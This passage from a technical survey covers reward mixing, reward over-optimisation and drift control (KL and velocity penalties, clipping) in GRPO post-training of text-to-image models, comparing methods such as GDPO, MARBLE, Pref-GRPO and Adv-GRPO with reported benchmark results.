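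### Why a fixed weight doesn't settle the trade-off

If the detector dominates the sum, the obvious fix is a larger weight on preference. But the influence of a reward depends on its spread within the group as well as its weight. For two rewards with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the advantage of image *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{w_1\sigma_1}{\sigma}\,z_{1,i}+\frac{w_2\sigma_2}{\sigma}\,z_{2,i}$$

where *z* is the image's normalised score on each reward, σ₁ and σ₂ are the rewards' standard deviations within the group, and σ is that of the weighted total. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.011 for preference and 0.5 for the detector. Preference would need a weight of about 45 to count equally.

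That weight stops being right as the model improves. Suppose 23 images in a group of 24 now pass the detector. The standard deviation of the detector's scores has fallen to 0.20, so preference counts 2.5 times as much. The detector has no influence once all 24 images pass, or when a prompt is so hard that they all fail.

Normalising each reward separately in effect gives the rewards new weights in every group. As with a single reward, it also magnifies differences that may be only noise, so a noisy reward counts as much as an informative one when the trainer adds them. If the detector fails one image out of 24, that image gets a detector advantage of −4.8, even if the detector missed an object that was there.

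To avoid this, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the group's standard deviation. It raises each image's distance from the group mean to a power above 1, keeps the sign, and rescales over the whole batch. With a power of 2, for example, CLIP scores spaced 0.01 apart get advantages 100 times as large as scores spaced 0.001 apart. On FLUX, this gave a GenEval score of 0.67, against 0.54 for DanceGRPO with the same rewards. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the gap was much smaller, at 0.53 against 0.51.

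### GDPO: separate normalisation as a method

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) studied separate normalisation in language models. Its method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, normalises each reward within the group, applies any weights, adds the results, and then normalises the sums over the whole batch. The last step keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards, and training sometimes failed without it.

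Their main argument is that adding first loses information. Take two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one output fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the better output passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and 1. Separate normalisation gives −2 and 2 in that case, before the batch step. (The paper divides by *G* − 1, so its figures are smaller by a constant factor.)

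Another example from Liu, Dong and colleagues doesn't work. Three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so plain GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero. They say that GDPO gives nonzero advantages here. This is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights.

The experiments still favour GDPO. On a tool-use task with rewards for correct calls and correct format, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. Format compliance was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO left format compliance at 0%.

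In the mathematics experiments, the model was rewarded for answering correctly and for using at most 4,000 tokens. Training another 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME accuracy from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO and to 29.4% with GDPO. The share of answers over the length limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and to 6.5% with GDPO.

These experiments also tested fixed weights on a 7-billion-parameter model. The length reward was much easier to earn, and training pushed it close to its maximum within about 100 steps. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint. A threshold worked better. When the model could earn the length reward only with a correct answer, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

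#### Separate normalisation for images

All of this evidence comes from text, but DanceGRPO had already applied the idea to images in May 2025, eight months before GDPO. It normalised the advantages for each reward separately and then summed them, because its reward models used different scales. *APE* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generation and editing.

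*Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest image comparison. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write words in a requested colour, with rewards for the text, its colour and PickScore. They divided PickScore by 26 to bring it near the range of the other rewards, but the spreads still differed. Adding the three rewards first, as in Flow-GRPO, raised text accuracy from 0.65 to 0.94 but PickScore only from 22.24 to 22.59. Multi-GRPO raised PickScore to 23.31, with about the same text and colour scores.

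Multi-GRPO also branches each image's denoising path into a tree, which could account for some of the gain. When Lyu and colleagues added the two changes one at a time, the tree alone improved PickScore a little, and adding separate normalisation improved it further.

Multi-GRPO normally divides the summed advantages by the number of rewards. In a test reported in its appendix, leaving out that division made the advantages three times as large without changing their proportions, yet it raised all three scores, with colour going from 0.952 to 0.984. The size of the update can therefore matter as much as the way the rewards are merged, which complicates comparisons between merging methods.

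### Trade-offs that no weighting removes

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. A result is Pareto-optimal if no other result dominates it, so improving it on one reward means losing on another.

Suppose a model's current image scores 0.6 for both preference and accuracy, and the only alternatives score 0.9 on one and 0.2 on the other. No weighting of the two rewards can then improve both scores. If preference gets more than 57% of the weight, the weighted sum is highest for the image with the higher preference score. If it gets less than 43%, the sum is highest for the more accurate image, and in between it is highest for the current image.

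Weighted sums can also miss a good compromise. If the balanced image scored (0.5, 0.5), one of the two extreme images would have a higher weighted sum whatever the weights. The balanced image would still have the highest geometric mean, at 0.50 against 0.42. The choice of formula can therefore determine which compromises the model can learn.

#### Sorting instead of weighting

*POCA* (2026), a method for drawing text in images, sorts the images in each GRPO group instead of weighting the rewards. Images that no other image dominates get positive advantages, those at the bottom of the same comparison get negative ones, and the rest get zero. In the four-image example, it would reinforce image 4, discourage image 1 and ignore the other two. This requires no assumption about how important each reward is, but it discards a lot of information. In the three-image case above, no image dominates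 another, so sorting gives no basis for choosing which to reinforce.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes three earlier methods that use the same idea. Parrot selects non-dominated samples for reinforcement learning. CaPO and BalancedPO are both based on DPO, but CaPO calibrates the rewards against each other, while BalancedPO takes a majority vote among them. According to the paper, the drawback of these methods is that they need extra modules or a lot of relabelling. Its own method uses optimal transport, a way of matching one set of points to another, to move each batch towards the Pareto frontier.

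#### Balancing the gradients

MARBLE combines the rewards by merging their gradients. Suppose the gradients of two rewards point 120° apart, and one is ten times as long as the other. The long one dominates their sum, so a small step along the sum lowers the other reward. If both gradients are first scaled to the same length, their average lies 60° from each, and a small enough step along it improves both rewards on that batch.

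With more rewards, MARBLE weights the gradients so that their combined vector is as short as possible, which guarantees that it doesn't point against any of them. If the combined vector is zero, no direction improves every reward. Zhao and colleagues report that a plain sum conflicted with at least one reward in 80% of batches, but they measured only five batches.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT on five rewards, four of which appear here:

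| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPS-v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| Weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.300 |
| One reward after another | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.346 |
| MARBLE, new weights every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.301 |
| MARBLE, new weights every 10 steps | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.355 |

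Normalising each reward separately and weighting them equally accounts for most of MARBLE's lead over the weighted sum on PickScore and HPS. This approach did worse on GenEval and text, which are harder to learn, but MARBLE's changing weights made up that loss. Doubling the fixed weights of those two rewards in the weighted sum did not have the same effect, giving 0.90 on GenEval and 0.92 on text.

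The theory only partly explains the result. The guarantee for each update applies only to the version that finds new weights at every step, and that version did about as badly as the weighted sum. The successful version smooths the weights over time and reuses them for the next nine steps in an ordinary weighted sum of normalised advantages. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in weights estimated from a single batch. Reusing the weights also raises training speed from 56% to 97% of the weighted sum's speed.

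Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure of weighted sums to "specialist" samples, which are informative for only some rewards. Their example is a picture of a cat, which has no bearing on a text reward. But if every cat picture in a group gets the same text score, subtracting the group mean removes that score. The harm must therefore come from rewards that vary within the group for reasons unrelated to the prompt, or that differ in scale.

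### Weighting by difficulty or reliability

Two methods adjust reward weights during training but make opposite assumptions about low scores. In *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation*, Wi, Kim and Kim (2026) treat low scores as a sign of difficulty. They give each object, attribute, count and relation in a prompt its own reward, normalise these rewards as in GDPO, and measure how each correlates with the others across the group. They then give more weight to rewards that tend to fall when the others rise.

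Each reward's weight is proportional to e^(1−α), where α is its average correlation with the other rewards. Three rewards with average correlations of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 get weights of about 0.22, 0.30 and 0.49. Wi and colleagues found that the share of conflicting pairs grew with the number of concepts in the prompt, and that their method kept it low on Stable Diffusion 3.5. With only two rewards, the method has no effect, because each has the same correlation with the other and so gets the same weight.

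Liu, Liang and colleagues (*Learning What to Trust*, 2025) treat low scores as a sign that the reward is unreliable. Their method, BPGO, compares a group's mean reward with a prior expectation, which for images is a running average of earlier groups. Groups that score above this expectation get a larger update, and those below it get a smaller one. Within each group, BPGO also widens the differences between images that score well above the expected level.

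The BPGO experiments used one reward at a time. On FLUX with HPSv2 as the reward, ordinary GRPO raised HPSv2 from 0.240 to 0.256 but lowered ImageReward, which was not used in training, from 1.15 to 1.06. With BPGO, HPSv2 rose only to 0.243, while ImageReward rose to 1.21. But a low group mean may just reflect a hard prompt, in which case BPGO learns least where the model most needs to improve.

### Mixtures in use

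Most published mixtures are simpler than these methods, usually pairing a score for appearance with a score for matching the prompt. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a unified model trained with Flow-GRPO, uses one reward model for each. Hong and colleagues list four parts in AR-GRPO's reward: HPS and CLIP for matching the prompt, MANIQA for image quality, and Qwen2.5-VL for realism.

DanceGRPO's results with HPS and CLIP show that adding a second reward can reduce the gain on the first. Trained on HPS alone, FLUX reached 0.372 on HPS, but its CLIP score fell from 0.405 to 0.376 and its images took on an unnatural, "oily" look. With both rewards, CLIP rose to 0.427 but HPS reached only 0.343, a gain about 43% smaller than with HPS alone. Training on HPS alone had also lowered FLUX's GenEval score, and adding CLIP reversed that fall. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, HPS alone had already raised GenEval, and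 adding CLIP barely changed it (0.522 against 0.521).

To choose the three rewards that T2I-R1 averages, Jiang, Guo and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with different combinations of rewards. The first two score columns come from T2I-CompBench, and the last comes from people's judgements of some of the models.

| Rewards | Colour | Spatial relations | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.206 | – |
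| Preference | 0.813 | 0.238 | – |
| Detector | 0.742 | 0.304 | – |
| Questions about the image | 0.817 | 0.297 | 0.218 |
| Fine-tuned yes-or-no judge | 0.782 | 0.330 | 1.775 |
| Preference + detector | 0.821 | 0.319 | 1.942 |
| Preference + detector + questions | 0.813 | 0.338 | 2.063 |
| All four | 0.760 | 0.280 | – |

Using questions alone as the reward gave good benchmark results, but people rated the resulting images far below the others. They preferred the images from the three-part mixture, which became T2I-R1's reward.

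Adding the fourth reward lowered both benchmark scores, even though it had done well on its own. Jiang, Guo and colleagues don't explain the drop. They averaged raw scores, so adding a reward also changed the influence of the other three. The result therefore doesn't show whether the fourth reward was a bad addition or just had the wrong weight.

They also intended the mixture to stop the model from exploiting any one reward. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with a detector only partly prevents such exploitation, because a mixture can't penalise a fault that none of its rewards detects.

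## How do image models exploit faults in the reward?

A reward only approximates what people want from an image, and training pushes the model towards whatever the reward measures. If a scorer slightly favours bright colours, brighter images get positive advantages and the model draws more of them, whether or not people like them. The reward can then rise while image quality falls. This is called over-optimisation, or in many papers reward hacking, although it requires no intention on the model's part.

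Image models can start exploiting faults in the reward early in training. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX with HPSv2 as the reward. The reward kept rising, but from about step 160 the images became severely over-saturated. When they used UnifiedReward instead, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark.

### How to detect it

The training reward rises whether or not the images improve, so researchers check for over-optimisation by also scoring the images with metrics not used in training. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) treats gains limited to the trained reward as a sign of reward hacking.

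A held-out metric can reveal that a model is exploiting the reward only if the metric's faults differ from the reward's. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they may share faults. After Wang and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2, its pictures tended to be over-saturated, yet PickScore, ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score all rose slightly. GenEval, which relies on object detectors, fell from 62.9 to 59.3.

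Simple image statistics can also help detect reward exploitation. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness, which over-optimisation can push to extremes. A steady drift in these statistics across unrelated prompts is a warning, though none of them measures quality.

The most direct way to check a gain in reward is to ask people. *Z-Reward* (2026) used blind comparisons on held-out prompts, and people's judgements confirmed the gains in its reward. Such tests are expensive and often small; *Manifold Drift*, for example, used 30 prompts.

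One symptom of reward exploitation is that all the images for a prompt become alike, which even people can miss if they judge images singly or in pairs. In their survey of GRPO, Liu and colleagues describe how a model can converge on the few styles and compositions that its reward model favours. The usual measure of diversity is the Vendi Score, roughly the number of distinct images in a set. DiverseGRPO, one of the methods the survey covers, sorts each group's images into clusters by their CLIP vectors and gives a bonus to images in small clusters. This raised the Vendi Score by 13% to 18% with no loss of quality.

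Optimising a reward doesn't always reduce variety. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains on a single reward but changes the starting noise. Two measures of diversity changed little, and two of image quality rose.

### Four rewards and their side effects

Hong and colleagues compared the faults of four rewards by training the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro separately with each one. The rewards were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, HPS combined with the detector, and a question-based reward from a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Each run used T2I-R1's training prompts and lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight metrics throughout.

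Each reward mainly improved its own family of metrics. Training on HPS raised HPS and an aesthetic score but lowered the scores for composition and for matching the prompt. The HPS-trained model produced images with vivid backgrounds and unrealistically saturated colours, and its metrics collapsed shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the question-based reward improved the match with the prompt but lowered the preference and aesthetic scores. These models produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, which made the objects easy to detect.

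Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but most of the improvement was still on HPS, and the images remained saturated. PickScore, UnifiedReward and the question-based metric VQAScore did not rise consistently in any of the four runs.

All four models also drew malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably penalises these faults. The results were similar when the starting model was the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro.

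The effect on overall image quality depended on the model. On WISE, where GPT-4o scores the images, all four rewards improved the small model's realism, aesthetics and match with the prompt. Its realism score started at only 0.36, so even a faulty reward had plenty of room to improve it. The larger model shows over-optimisation more clearly. HPS training raised its aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and slightly reduced its match with the prompt.

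### A reward for well-formed objects

Hong and colleagues also calculated each model's accuracy on their 202 pairs of clean and defective images, counting a tie as half right. HPS scored 0.53, about the same as guessing, and ImageReward scored 0.68, the highest of the existing models. Two measures of appearance did worse than chance. An aesthetic score got 0.42, and MANIQA, the image-quality model in AR-GRPO's reward, got 0.39. Adding either to a mixture of rewards could therefore encourage defects.

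They then built ArtifactReward, which scored 0.80. Its reward is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic defects. A language model repeatedly rewrote the question based on the mistakes it led to, using about 200 example images. The final version lists specific problems, such as irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

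For one pair of images with the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", the detector gave both images 1.0 and the question-based reward gave both 0. HPS scored the defective image higher, 0.299 to 0.280. Only ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher, 0.84 to 0.48.

Adding ArtifactReward to each training run on the small model gave these WISE scores:

| Training reward | Realism | With ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | With ArtifactReward |
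|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.38 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Question-based | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS + detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Realism and the match with the prompt improved in all four runs. Aesthetics fell only in runs that included HPS, and improved with the detector alone. The drop therefore probably comes from undoing the vivid colours that HPS encourages, which GPT-4o had rated as attractive.

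ArtifactReward's question concerns only the image, not the prompt, so a model could raise this reward by avoiding whatever is hard to draw, such as hands, crowds or complicated machinery. The other reward in the mixture has to prevent this, and the better match with the prompt suggests that it did. A judge might also mistake a strange scene that the prompt requested for a defect, despite the instruction about artistic styles. ArtifactReward was still wrong on 39 of the 202 pairs, so longer training could favour the defects it misses.

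### Small differences, full-sized updates

GRPO can make a reward's faults worse, because dividing by the group's standard deviation hides how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, although the differences are 200 times smaller.

Every scorer makes small errors. If these errors are independent of true quality, the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from error is

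$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2+\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

If the reward's errors are about 0.001, they account for a negligible share of the variation in reward when the images' true quality varies by 0.2, but for half of it when true quality varies by only 0.001. GRPO still updates the model about as strongly in both cases.

Wang and colleagues call the result an illusory advantage and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. They observed that HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores than UnifiedReward and also caused problems earlier in training. Such near-ties are common when the images in a group separate late in denoising. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with E-GRPO, the scores of these images differed only about as much as 10% random noise would change the score of a finished picture.

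Normalisation makes images drift in one direction only when the scorer has a consistent bias and the images in a group are similar. If a scorer gives darker images an extra 0.001, this hardly matters when the images differ greatly in quality, but it can decide the ranking when they are nearly equal. Normalisation then turns the 0.001 into a full-sized push towards darkness. Random errors are amplified too, but they favour dark images in some groups and bright ones in others, so they largely cancel out over many prompts. They slow training without giving it a consistent direction.

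The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested this on language models and found that rewards rose faster and peaked higher. For images, Sun and colleagues go further and use super-linear advantages, which on FLUX avoided the drop in GenEval score that DanceGRPO caused.

Sun and colleagues' remedy did not remove every side effect. On the long prompts of UniGenBench++, a test scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, FLUX's score fell from 69.2 to 65.7 with DanceGRPO and to 68.3 with the remedy. On the short prompts, both methods lowered its score for writing text inside images from 37.6 to 28.2. Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness on long prompts to the training data, which was mostly short prompts.

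Dropping the group's standard deviation causes two problems. First, the size of the updates now depends on the reward's units, so Sun and colleagues rescale over the whole batch. Second, prompts whose images get widely spread scores dominate training. The model then learns little from small score differences, even when they are real, as when two good images differ only in one badly drawn hand.

### Win rates instead of scores

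Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. UnifiedReward-Think picks the better image in every pair from a group. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons it wins, so an image that beats five of the seven others in a group of eight gets 5/7, or about 0.71. GRPO then normalises the win rates as usual.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. They also built UniGenBench, a benchmark of 600 detailed prompts and the predecessor of UniGenBench++. In the fifth row of the table, the rewards are win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores.

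| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Pref-GRPO did best on every measure, and its images did not become too dark or too saturated. Its largest gains over UnifiedReward were on UniGenBench, at 12.7 points for writing text and 12.0 points for logical reasoning. The same procedure generated the training prompts and the UniGenBench prompts, which may be why the overall gain was larger on UniGenBench than on GenEval. These are all automatic scores, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge for UniGenBench, agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of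 400 checks.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for these results is less convincing than the results themselves. They argue that win rates avoid the illusory advantage because they are spread between 0 and 1. But four clearly ranked images always have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Any four evenly spaced scores get these same advantages, however similar the images are. A judge with a slight preference for dark images could therefore still push the model towards darker images.

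Win rates do limit the effect of an unusually high score. Suppose seven images score between 3.10 and 3.16, in steps of 0.01, and an eighth scores 3.40. The eighth image's advantage is 2.59 with ordinary scores, but with win rates it is 1.53, however large its lead. This cap reduces the damage if a strange image gets a far higher score than it deserves.

Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates helps separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. The conversion largely prevented the drift towards darkness, but it accounts for only 0.7 of Pref-GRPO's 5.8-point lead over UnifiedReward on UniGenBench. Most of the lead probably comes from a judge that compares two images directly.

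Wang and colleagues also tested the method with an unreliable judge by reversing 10% of the comparisons at random. The GenEval score fell only from 70.5 to 70.1. Random reversals largely cancel out, so this doesn't test the effect of a consistent bias in the judge.

The comparisons take extra computation. A group of eight images needs 28 comparisons, which increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With groups of 16, the time increased from 5 to 22 seconds.

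Win rates also hide whether the model is improving, because without ties their average within a group is always 0.5, whether the images are excellent or terrible. The best of eight bad images still gets a strong positive advantage. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses such rewards mathematically, with experiments on language models. It shows that GRPO strengthens the effect of within-group win rates, by a factor of 8/7 in a group of eight, even though no update can change their average.

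According to their analysis, such an update isn't the gradient of any single objective, so training is not guaranteed to converge. If a judge prefers photographs to paintings, paintings to cartoons, and cartoons to photographs, the model could in principle keep cycling through the three styles. Wang and colleagues' training was stable, but they did not test for such cycling.

### Updating the reward during training

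Another approach is to correct the reward model once its faults begin to show. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with Adv-GRPO in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, and tested it on Stable Diffusion 3. They collected high-quality reference images and found that existing reward models often gave them low scores. If the image model's outputs score higher on average than the references, they take this as a sign of possible reward hacking.

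At that point, training also updates the reward model. With PickScore, it adjusts the last two layers of the image encoder so that reference images score higher and generated images score lower. GRPO then continues with the corrected reward. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones while a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

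A fixed rule can't learn in this way, so for text rendering Mao and colleagues add a second reward, the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference. They also tried a third approach that needs no preference model. They trained a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a general vision model, to distinguish references from generated images, using both whole images and small patches. The classifier's output is the reward.

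Twelve evaluators made 12,000 pairwise comparisons of images from these models. Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO reached almost the same PickScore (22.78 and 22.82, up from 21.70), but the evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality in 70% of comparisons. Models with nearly the same reward can therefore differ in quality. On text rendering, both methods reached 91% accuracy, and evaluators preferred the look of Adv-GRPO's images in 85.3% of comparisons.

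Some of the original bias remained in Adv-GRPO. Compared with the untrained model, the PickScore version produced images that were more attractive but somewhat lower in quality, and the text version's images were somewhat less appealing. The DINOv2 version improved on the untrained model in aesthetics, quality and match with the prompt, and won 72.4% of the comparisons on aesthetics. But it learned specific skills less well, with text accuracy rising only from 59% to 69% and its GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69.

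The references are also an advantage that Flow-GRPO didn't have. They were generated by Qwen-Image, a stronger model than Stable Diffusion 3, so some of the gain may come from imitating a better model. Ordinary fine-tuning on references is a fairer baseline, and evaluators preferred the DINOv2 version to it in over 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality. Imitation through fine-tuning therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement.

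With Adv-GRPO, the model can exploit a new shortcut by copying features of the references that have nothing to do with quality. Mao and colleagues show that style transfers easily. Stable Diffusion 3 adopted anime or science-fiction styles when the references were in those styles. References from Qwen-Image could pass on that model's tendencies in the same way, including its mistakes. Using only 200 references brought the generated images as close to the references, by DINO similarity, as using the full set. The method therefore needs few references, but a small and possibly unrepresentative collection can determine how all the model's images look.

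Adversarial training can also reduce variety, because a generator may come to produce only a few kinds of image that reliably fool the discriminator. The human evaluation compared images in pairs, so it could not show whether the images for each prompt had become more alike.

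## How is the model kept from drifting too far during training?

Trainers can limit how far updates move the model, even if they can't remove every fault from the reward. They usually do this with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO with and without this penalty on three tasks, setting its weight β to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore. They measured side effects on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, using measures that included DeQA, a model that scores images for distortion and damaged texture.

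| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

For GenEval and text, the penalty prevented most of the damage and barely lowered the final score. Neither reward measures image quality, so without the penalty nothing in the objective discouraged the model from making lower-quality images.

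With PickScore as the reward, image quality didn't decline with or without the penalty, probably because PickScore overlaps with the quality metrics. But without the penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The table has no column for variety. Even with the penalty, the model still exploited the reward on some prompts.

### The cost in training time

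The penalty slows early training, so runs that used it took longer to reach the same reward. Liu and colleagues also found that stopping an unpenalised run early is no substitute for the penalty, which let the model reach the full reward and keep its image quality.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the penalty lowers scores for a fixed number of training steps. After 2,000 steps on the same base model, the GenEval score was 0.81 with a penalty of β = 0.01 and 0.94 without one. After 600 steps on text rendering, accuracy was 0.86 with the penalty and 0.92 without.

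They also trained the model to draw one to nine objects. After 2,000 steps, its accuracy was 77% without a penalty, 56% with β = 0.01 and 41% with β = 0.04. When asked for ten objects, the base model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 28% for the model trained without a penalty, 27% with β = 0.01 and 9% with β = 0.04.

The mathematics of the penalty explains why it can block both good and bad changes. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible model draws image *x* with probability

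$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and one image scores 1 point higher than another. If the reference model is equally likely to draw either, the trained model favours the higher-scoring image by a factor of e², about 7.4, even if the extra point comes from a fault in the reward. If the reference model is 100 times less likely to draw the higher-scoring image, the trained model is still about 14 times less likely to draw it, even if it deserves the point. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the formula describes it only roughly.

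### A weighted distance between velocities

As in the earlier one-number example, the penalty for a random step of size *h* depends on how far apart the two models' means are. It can be rewritten as a comparison of their predicted velocities. In the sampler's update, changing the velocity from *v*_ref to *v*_θ moves the mean by

$$-\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)h\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}})$$

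Squaring this shift and dividing by twice the step's variance, σ²*h*, gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{h}{2\sigma_t^2}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Flow-GRPO sets σ² to *a*²*t*/(1 − *t*). Substituting this turns the second term in the bracket into *a*²/2 at every step, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{h\,(1+a^2/2)^2}{2a^2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

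With *a* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.1, the weight on the squared distance is about 1.42 at *t* = 0.1, 0.16 at *t* = 0.5 and 0.018 at *t* = 0.9. The same change in velocity is therefore penalized 81 times as heavily near the end of sampling (*t* = 0.1) as near the beginning (*t* = 0.9). Raising β increases every weight but does not change this ratio.

The weighting correctly measures KL divergence, because early steps add more noise, which makes a given shift in the mean harder to detect. But those steps determine the layout of the picture, and in use the model runs the deterministic sampler, which adds no noise to mask the shift.

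For ByteDance's UniGRPO, Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore dropped the weighting and penalised the plain squared distance ‖*v*_θ − *v*_ref‖² at every trained step. They compared three training runs:

- Without a penalty, the reward on validation prompts rose and then fell, and the images developed unnatural, over-saturated textures.
- With the standard KL penalty, the training reward dropped considerably, a sign that β was large enough to matter. Grid-like artefacts still appeared by step 250, and the researchers stopped the run.
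- With the velocity penalty, training was stable and textures stayed realistic.

UniGRPO trains three consecutive steps near the noisy start of a 25-step run, where the standard penalty has its smallest weight. That may be why the standard penalty failed in UniGRPO but worked in Flow-GRPO, which trains steps across the whole run. The evidence is limited to reward curves and sample images, and only one setting of the standard penalty was tested, so a different β might have done better. The velocity penalty covers only the image part of the model, and UniGRPO sets the KL weight for the written reasoning to zero.

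### Why clipping misses confident updates

Clipping should also limit drift, because it removes the gradient once the importance ratio has moved far enough. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that clipping rarely removes the gradient for high-scoring images in flow-matching models.

Let Δμ be the old model's mean for a step minus the updated model's, and ε the noise that the sampler drew. The logarithm of the importance ratio is then

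$$\log\rho=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{h}}$$

The first term is never positive, while the second is positive or negative depending on the noise and averages zero. In the earlier example with a one-number image, the first term was −0.006 and the second was ±0.11, so the first hardly mattered. A real image has thousands of numbers, so the negative terms add up while the random ones partly cancel. If 10,000 numbers each shifted by the same amount as in the example, the negative terms would total −63 and the random part would typically be about ±11, so almost every ratio would be below 1. Token probabilities have the same bias, but a language model has a separate ratio for each token, so the bias doesn't build up within one ratio.

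For an image with a positive advantage, clipping takes effect only when the ratio rises above 1 + ε, where ε is the clipping limit, not the noise. In Wang and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run, the ratio never rose that high. Ratios fell below 1 − ε, where clipping limits the updates against low-scoring images, only at the last trained step. The noise is low at that step, and dividing by a small σ spreads the ratios out. Clipping therefore cut off some of the updates against low-scoring images but none of the updates that reinforced high-scoring ones.

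GRPO-Guard corrects the ratio by adding back the negative term and multiplying by the standard deviation of the step:

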